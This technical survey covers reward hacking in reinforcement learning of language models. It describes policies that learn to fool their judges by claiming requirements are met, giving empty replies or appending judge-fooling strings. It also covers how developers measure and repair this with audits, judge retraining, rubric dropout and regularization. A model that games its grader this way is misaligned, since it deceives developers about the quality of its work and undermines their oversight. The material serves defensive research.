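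Prediction-powered inference needs the human-labelled outputs to come from the same source as the rest, and the model must not have learned from those labels, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) notes. Rogan–Gladen allows calibration outputs from another source if the error rates are the same there. Lee and colleagues prefer it because old calibration data may contain a different share of correct answers. Fiedler prefers prediction-powered inference because the error rates often change from one model to another. When the model's labels are uninformative, the best λ is close to zero, so prediction-powered inference relies almost entirely on the human labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes unstable.

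Fiedler's concern is more serious for a policy in training, because the policy may be learning to produce outputs that the auditor misjudges. Human labels from the current checkpoint satisfy the assumption behind prediction-powered inference, so that method is the better default. However, it does not make up for a very poor judge. In the biology comparison, it identified the more accurate model but overestimated the difference about threefold.

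### Several outputs from the same prompt

All the intervals so far assume that the labelled outputs are independent. Outputs for one prompt often share the same mistake, so labelling eight of them tells the developer less than labelling outputs for eight different prompts. If the audit takes m outputs from each prompt and their labels have a correlation of ρ, the formula that Kohli used for correlated judges applies here too, and the sample is worth only

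n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent outputs. Say the 400 passes come from 50 prompts, with eight passes each and ρ = 0.5. They are then worth about 89 independent outputs, and the interval around 3.0% widens from 1.7%–5.2% to about 1%–9%. If ρ is close to 1 and the audit finds no bad outputs, the upper bound is about 3/50, or 6%, instead of 0.75%.

Errors often cluster this way, as they did on the leaky tasks in Zhang's runs. The simplest solution is to spread the labels over as many prompts as possible.

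If the audit includes several outputs per prompt, the developer can calculate the interval with a cluster bootstrap. The developer draws whole prompts at random with replacement, recalculates the estimate from all their outputs, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did this with 82 scientific papers as the clusters. In each of 10,000 rounds, it also redrew the judge's sensitivity and specificity from their plausible ranges, so the interval also included uncertainty about the judge. METR resampled individual code changes, although several models had attempted each issue, so its intervals are probably somewhat too narrow for conclusions about new issues.

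### Following the bad share through training

An audit's results apply only to the checkpoint that was sampled. The next checkpoint is a different policy, so auditing it requires a fresh sample. Relabelling old outputs cannot show what the policy has learned since.

Human audits are too imprecise to detect small changes. With 400 labels at each of two checkpoints, a rise from 3% to 6% in the share of passing outputs that are bad is only about two standard errors. Having an 80% chance of detecting that rise requires about 750 labels per checkpoint. A developer who calculates a 95% interval at each of 20 checkpoints should expect about one interval to miss the true value.

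A held-out judge, one the policy never trains against, can score far more outputs. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to 1,000 questions from another benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so they could afford it for periodic measurement but not as the reward.

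Both scores rose at first. The held-out judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the held-out score fell 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues base their conclusion on the two scores moving in opposite directions, not on the size of the gap between them. A gap can exist because one judge is more lenient, and it can grow without any exploitation. If a share a of the policy's outputs is good, a judge that accepts a share t of good outputs and r of bad ones passes a share r + (t − r)a of all outputs. If the training judge has t = 0.95 and r = 0.10, and the held-out judge has t = 0.65 and r = 0.05, the gap between their pass rates doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points as the share of good outputs rises from 20% to 60%. But as long as each judge's error rates stay fixed and t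 exceeds r for both, the two scores rise and fall together. If one rises while the other falls, at least one judge's error rates have changed.

The judge that changed may not be the one used in training. To rule out a fault in the held-out judge, Yang and colleagues also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly credited and how the policy's answers had changed. Both analyses gave evidence of template-like shortcuts.

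The same judge can provide a second score if its instructions are changed. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that one policy had learned to state that its answer met the requirements without providing the required content. At step 600, a keyword search found such language in 75.2% of its answers and in 1.7% of another policy's. The researchers then had the training judge regrade those answers with instructions to give no credit for such claims. The first policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's only from 0.894 to 0.889. For their final comparison, they used an independent judge that had to quote the supporting text, and they checked the quotations against the answer. The researchers could write the stricter instructions only because they had already identified the problem.

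A policy can also fool a judge that it never trained against, as in the experiments where a policy learned refusals that both judges rewarded. The developer therefore still needs some human labels at each checkpoint, and prediction-powered inference can combine them with the held-out judge's labels. Suppose the held-out judge marks 2% of passes as bad at each of two checkpoints, while people find 3% bad at the first and 9% at the second. The gap between the two estimates has grown from 1 point to 7, which suggests that the policy has started to fool the held-out judge too.

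## Repairing the gate and limiting the search during training

When training exploits a gate, the developer can retrain the gate on its errors, replace it with a trusted check on some steps, or vary it from step to step. The developer can instead leave the gate unchanged and limit how far training can move the policy.

### Retraining a judge on its errors

Retraining a judge requires examples of what it wrongly accepts. Li and colleagues built AdvJudge-Zero to find them without gradients or hand-picked examples. The method gives a model a question and a cue to write the last step of a solution, then follows the model's most probable continuations for up to seven tokens. It submits each resulting string to the judge as a response and keeps those that turn a "no" into a "yes". Because these strings are probable outputs of a language model, a policy might write them too.

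In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, more than 90% of questions had at least one string, among those found, that fooled the judge when it replaced the whole response. This is a worst case, because a question counts if any string works. For Llama-3.3-70B on competition mathematics, the best single string worked on 33% of questions, the best 70 together on 71%, and all 936 on 99.9%.

Adding a string to the end of a wrong solution is more realistic, since a policy usually attempts the problem. The success rate was then 58% for the specialized mathematics judge Omni-Judge, 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B, and at most 23% for judges from the Qwen and Gemma families. These figures still overstate the chance that a given output passes, because they count a success if any of hundreds of strings works.

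Filtering responses can fix some of a checker's errors without retraining it. Nearly all the strings taken from other models' text and used against Omni-Judge contained formatting markers or pieces of a judging template. Excluding those strings lowered its false-pass rate from 30.4% to 1.4%, so stripping such markers from responses should prevent most of its false passes. For Qwen3-30B, the rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text also fooled it.

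For the retraining, Li and colleagues trained a small add-on to each judge with 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in untidy formats, which the judge should accept. The rest were realistic wrong answers and the strings from the search, some alone and some inside plausible solutions. The table gives the share of questions on which at least one string still fooled the judge:

| Judge | Strings available for retraining | Strings from other model families | Strings from a new search |
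|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, original | 99.1% | 30.4% | Not reported |
| Omni-Judge, strings sampled as found | 0% | 32.3% | 31.0% |
| Omni-Judge, equal weight for each type | 0.2% | 10.0% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, original | 99.4% | 98.3% | Not reported |
| Qwen3-30B, strings sampled as found | 3.7% | 0.4% | 10.3% |

A developer who tested the second version of Omni-Judge only on known errors would have measured a false-pass rate of zero, even though the retraining had not reduced false passes on strings from other model families.

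### Why variety mattered more than number

Li and colleagues sorted the strings into nine types by visible features. Two types made up 230 of the 265 strings available for retraining Omni-Judge, so a judge trained on them without reweighting had few training examples of the other seven. On one dataset, 99% of that judge's remaining errors came from a single type that was rare in the training set. Giving each type equal weight cut the false-pass rate from 32% to 10% with the same 265 strings.

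Smaller sets show the effect more clearly. Retraining on ten strings that covered all nine types brought the rate down to 4%, while retraining on the ten that had fooled judges on the most questions resulted in 98%, far worse than no retraining. Fifty strings, 41 of them from two types, resulted in 99.9%. Five strings of different types brought the rate down to 1.3%, but the judge then rejected 16.5% of correct answers. Each figure comes from one retraining, so chance may explain part of the spread. For a judge with a more balanced set of strings, the rate stayed at or below 1% regardless of how many strings were used.

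The first errors to repair are those that a policy can repeat on many prompts. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this in *Wrong the Same Way* by training a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, a setup small enough for them to calculate the probability of every answer exactly. They compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. One removed a wrong answer that the gate accepted on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that the gate accepted on only one or a few problems each. True accuracy after training was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew from 8 percentage points to 38.

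This happens because the network uses the same parameters for every problem. Accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on all of them, and rejecting it makes it less likely on all of them. The pass rate stayed above 97% under both repairs, so the training reward would not have shown which one was better. A language model's errors are rarely all the same string, and nobody has yet measured the effect at that scale.

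### Training against the retrained judge

Li and colleagues then trained a policy with half a billion parameters on 500 competition problems. They ran ten seeds against the original Qwen3-30B judge and ten against the retrained one. Each run sampled 8,000 outputs and counted as collapsed if at least 200 were false passes. Five of the ten runs collapsed with the original judge and none with the retrained one. The average number of false passes fell from 655 to 42. On school arithmetic, the number of collapsed runs fell from three in ten to none.

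Most of the original judge's false passes were empty replies. Retraining cut these from 11,594 to 74 across both datasets, although the search had not targeted them.

The result is strong evidence for retraining, with some limits. Ten runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 26%. Two of the ten runs on competition problems still ended in very short outputs. The retrained judge learned from strings sampled as found, which worked as well as equal weighting for Qwen3-30B, so these runs don't test whether variety helps.

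The retrained Qwen3-30B also still had errors. A search through its own likely text found no strings that fooled it among 807 candidates, but strings from a new search of two other models fooled it on 10% of questions. A policy trained for longer, or one from another model family, might find some of these errors. Li and colleagues did not test a second round of retraining.

A judge that resists such strings can still fail during training. Strings from other models produced false passes from a judge called general-verifier on less than 4% of questions, and the judge had also held up in the training run by Huang and colleagues. But all five of Li and colleagues' training runs against it collapsed. When a response broke off before giving an answer, the judge generated an answer in its own reasoning and passed the response.

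### Using a trusted check on some steps

If a trusted check takes too many resources to run at every training step, the developer can run it at some of them. Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty checker with the exact one in their arithmetic experiments. Where the faulty checker alone had caused a plateau, using the exact checker for one step in ten was usually enough to turn the plateau into a delay. Where it had caused a collapse, one exact step in ten slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing it required one in two.

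The difference probably comes from how the faulty steps change the policy. In a plateau, nearly every output soon passes, so the faulty steps stop changing the policy and it learns only from the exact steps. In a collapse, the faulty steps reward behaviour that makes answers worse, and nine of them outweigh one exact step.

In most cases the alternation did not remove the exploit. The policy learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic, and the faulty checker's false-pass rate still rose to 100%. By then the checker could no longer tell good outputs from bad ones, so the developer could not safely drop the exact steps or use that checker to evaluate the policy.

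With 256 outputs per step and 500 steps, using the exact check on one step in ten requires 12,800 trusted verdicts, and using it on one step in two requires 64,000. Those numbers are easily manageable when the check is a program but impractical for most panels of experts.

### Correcting the update with audits

Moya and colleagues use fewer trusted labels by auditing only some of the outputs that pass. In a simulated policy, lowering the probability of the false passes found in the audit initially made good passes less likely too, because the two kinds share features.

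Their method therefore removes part of the correction. Let v be the direction in parameter space that raises the pass rate fastest, and w the direction that raises the probability of false passes fastest. Training follows v and adds

−λ · (w − (w·v / v·v) · v)

where λ sets the strength. The bracket is the part of w at right angles to v. Moving against it makes false passes less likely without, for a very small step, changing how fast the pass rate rises. Every pass is either good or false, so whatever the correction takes from false passes goes to good ones. It reduces false passes only if it is stronger than the push towards them from the gate's reward.

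The language-model test was the digit-replacement task described earlier, in which ordinary GRPO left only 2.2% of outputs correct. At the end of training, 97.2% of outputs were correct when every accepted output was audited, and 95.2% when a random quarter were audited.

The task suited the method because false passes were common from the start and nearly all came from one behaviour, so even a partial audit found many examples. Rare errors are harder to correct. If a step produces 256 passes, 3% of them false, and the developer audits 1% of the passes, the audit finds a false pass in about one step out of 13. With the audit weights described earlier, that one output counts 100 times, so a single correction may point in a poor direction. Moya and colleagues' guarantee also assumes exact gradients, correct labels and audits that cover every false pass the policy produces.

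### Varying the rubric from step to step

A shortcut is most valuable when it earns reward on every step. Rubric Dropout, from Yang and colleagues, makes the reward less predictable. At each step, it randomly drops a fraction f of the rubric criteria for each prompt and scores all 16 responses to that prompt on the rest. This adds almost no overhead because the judge already grades every criterion in a single call.

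Dropping criteria adds noise, mostly to the scores of responses whose advantage depends on one criterion, but on average it does not change which responses score better. Suppose response A beats its group's average by 4 points on a single criterion, and response B by 1 point on each of four criteria. At f = 0.5, both have an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation of that lead is 2 for A and 1 for B. A response that is good in several ways therefore gets a steadier signal. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

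They again compared the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the policy with 8 billion parameters, the averages over steps 400 to 600 were:

| Questions | Dropout | Gap between the judges, in points | Stronger judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 40.3 | 28.2% |
| Medical | About 50% | 38.4 | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 37.2 | 50.4% |
| Science | About 50% | 29.5 | 57.4% |

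The effect is substantial on science questions. On medical questions it is small enough that a repeat might not show it, since each setting was run only once. The gap on medical questions widened slightly with a policy of 1.7 billion parameters.

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. With dropout, the stronger judge's score on science questions fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without it. On medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

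Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because one copy can still reward a shortcut when the other is dropped. With two copies and f = 0.5, both are dropped on only a quarter of the steps. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to half, and it further improved the stronger judge's scores.

Rubric Dropout can't be used if the gate is a single yes/no question, because it needs several criteria to vary. It also should not help much when the judge wrongly passes an output on every criterion, since the output then passes whichever criteria remain.

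### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty is the usual limit on the search. A stronger penalty keeps the mix of good and false passes on each prompt closer to the starting policy's, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. For wrong answers that each passed the check on one problem, Li, Pandey and Chen found that unrestricted training pushed false passes below their starting level. A strong KL penalty prevented that drop, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

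In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) propose limiting the search without tying the policy to its starting point. Gradient regularization penalizes the size of the reward's gradient, which steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change to the policy changes the reward a lot. They argue that true quality usually changes smoothly, so a sharp peak in the reward is probably an error.

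They trained two policies on school arithmetic, either with a rule-based answer check or with a small judge model that scored answers from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on test questions, which was 3.0% and 37.5% before training:

| Limit | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy | Rules, 0.5B policy | Rules, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
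| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Gradient regularization was the most effective limit throughout, but improving the gate helped more than any limit. No policy trained against the judge did as well as one trained against the rules without a limit. The KL penalty also lowered the smaller policy's score by 8 points when the gate was already sound.

The extra computation is minor. In one setup, each update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the outputs took 7.4 seconds.

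Gradient regularization can fail where the reward is flat and wrong, as Ackermann and colleagues warn, although they did not observe this. A pass/fail gate that accepts a whole family of empty replies seems a likely case, because small changes to a policy that gives such replies would not affect its reward. In the simulated policy that Moya and colleagues used, false passes became more common under gradient regularization.

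SignCert-PO, Ono and colleagues' method described earlier, weights each output by 1 − ε/Δ. Here Δ is the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would reverse the sign of the output's advantage, and ε sets the strength of the adjustment. The most fragile outputs, those with Δ below ε, get a negative weight, which reverses the sign of their advantage in the update.

On a summarization task, a policy with 1 billion parameters won 60% of its comparisons with human-written summaries under SignCert-PO and 21% under an ordinary version of GRPO. A different policy with 1.5 billion parameters did about equally well under the two methods, winning 66% and 67%. Both methods took about the same time per step. When the KL penalty was very weak, the policy collapsed with or without SignCert-PO, so the method complements a KL penalty rather than replacing it. Ono and colleagues tested it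 only on learned scores. It also does little about confident errors, since a large Δ means nearly full weight.

Early stopping limits how long the search runs. The developer scores each checkpoint with a trusted check and keeps the best one. In the science run without Rubric Dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% around step 200, 10 points above the later average with dropout. The developer can identify the peak only after the score has fallen for a while, so they have to keep saving and scoring checkpoints past it. Stopping early also gives up whatever the policy would have learned later. In the summarization experiment, the ordinary run's best checkpoint still scored below the final SignCert-PO policy.

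### Why these limits come without a guarantee

A limit that uses only the policy and the gate is not guaranteed to remove false passes while keeping good ones. As explained earlier, the training record would look the same if the good and false passes swapped labels, so the limit would produce the same update either way. If that update made false passes less likely under one labelling, it would make good passes less likely under the other. Moya and colleagues prove this for any correction calculated from the training record of a pass/fail gate, including KL penalties and gradient regularization.

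Such a limit works when its assumption is true. A KL penalty relies on the starting policy's mix of passes being good, gradient regularization on errors being sharp peaks, and SignCert-PO on errors being easy to reverse. Only trusted labels can show whether the assumption holds for a particular gate. Labels also help set the strength of the limit. For example, Ono and colleagues used their gold model to choose the settings for every method they compared. The theorem does not apply to early stopping on a trusted score, because the score brings in outside information.

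### What to do once exploitation appears

1. Stop the run, and keep the checkpoints, outputs and verdicts. Every further step reinforces the behaviour, and a stronger KL penalty would only slow it.
2. Measure the problem. Label random samples of passes from several checkpoints, sort the bad ones by kind, and find out when each kind began to spread and on how many prompts it works.
3. Repair the gate, starting with the kinds that work on the most prompts. Retrain on a similar number of examples of each kind, along with good outputs that look like them, and check that the new gate still accepts good work. If no repair is good enough, use a trusted check on some steps or remove the affected prompts.
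4. Return to a checkpoint from before the behaviour spread, which may be well before the gate's score and the trusted score diverged. In the earlier physics example, the starting policy hedged between two answers in 0.05% of its outputs. If the repaired judge still passes 10% of hedged replies, a run from that policy begins with 0.005% of its outputs being false passes of this kind. A policy that already hedges in 40% of its outputs would begin with 4%.
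5. Retest the repaired gate with a new search, using different random seeds and text from several model families. Then run several pilots from the chosen checkpoint, each long enough to pass the step at which the exploitation first took hold, and go on auditing passes when full training resumes.
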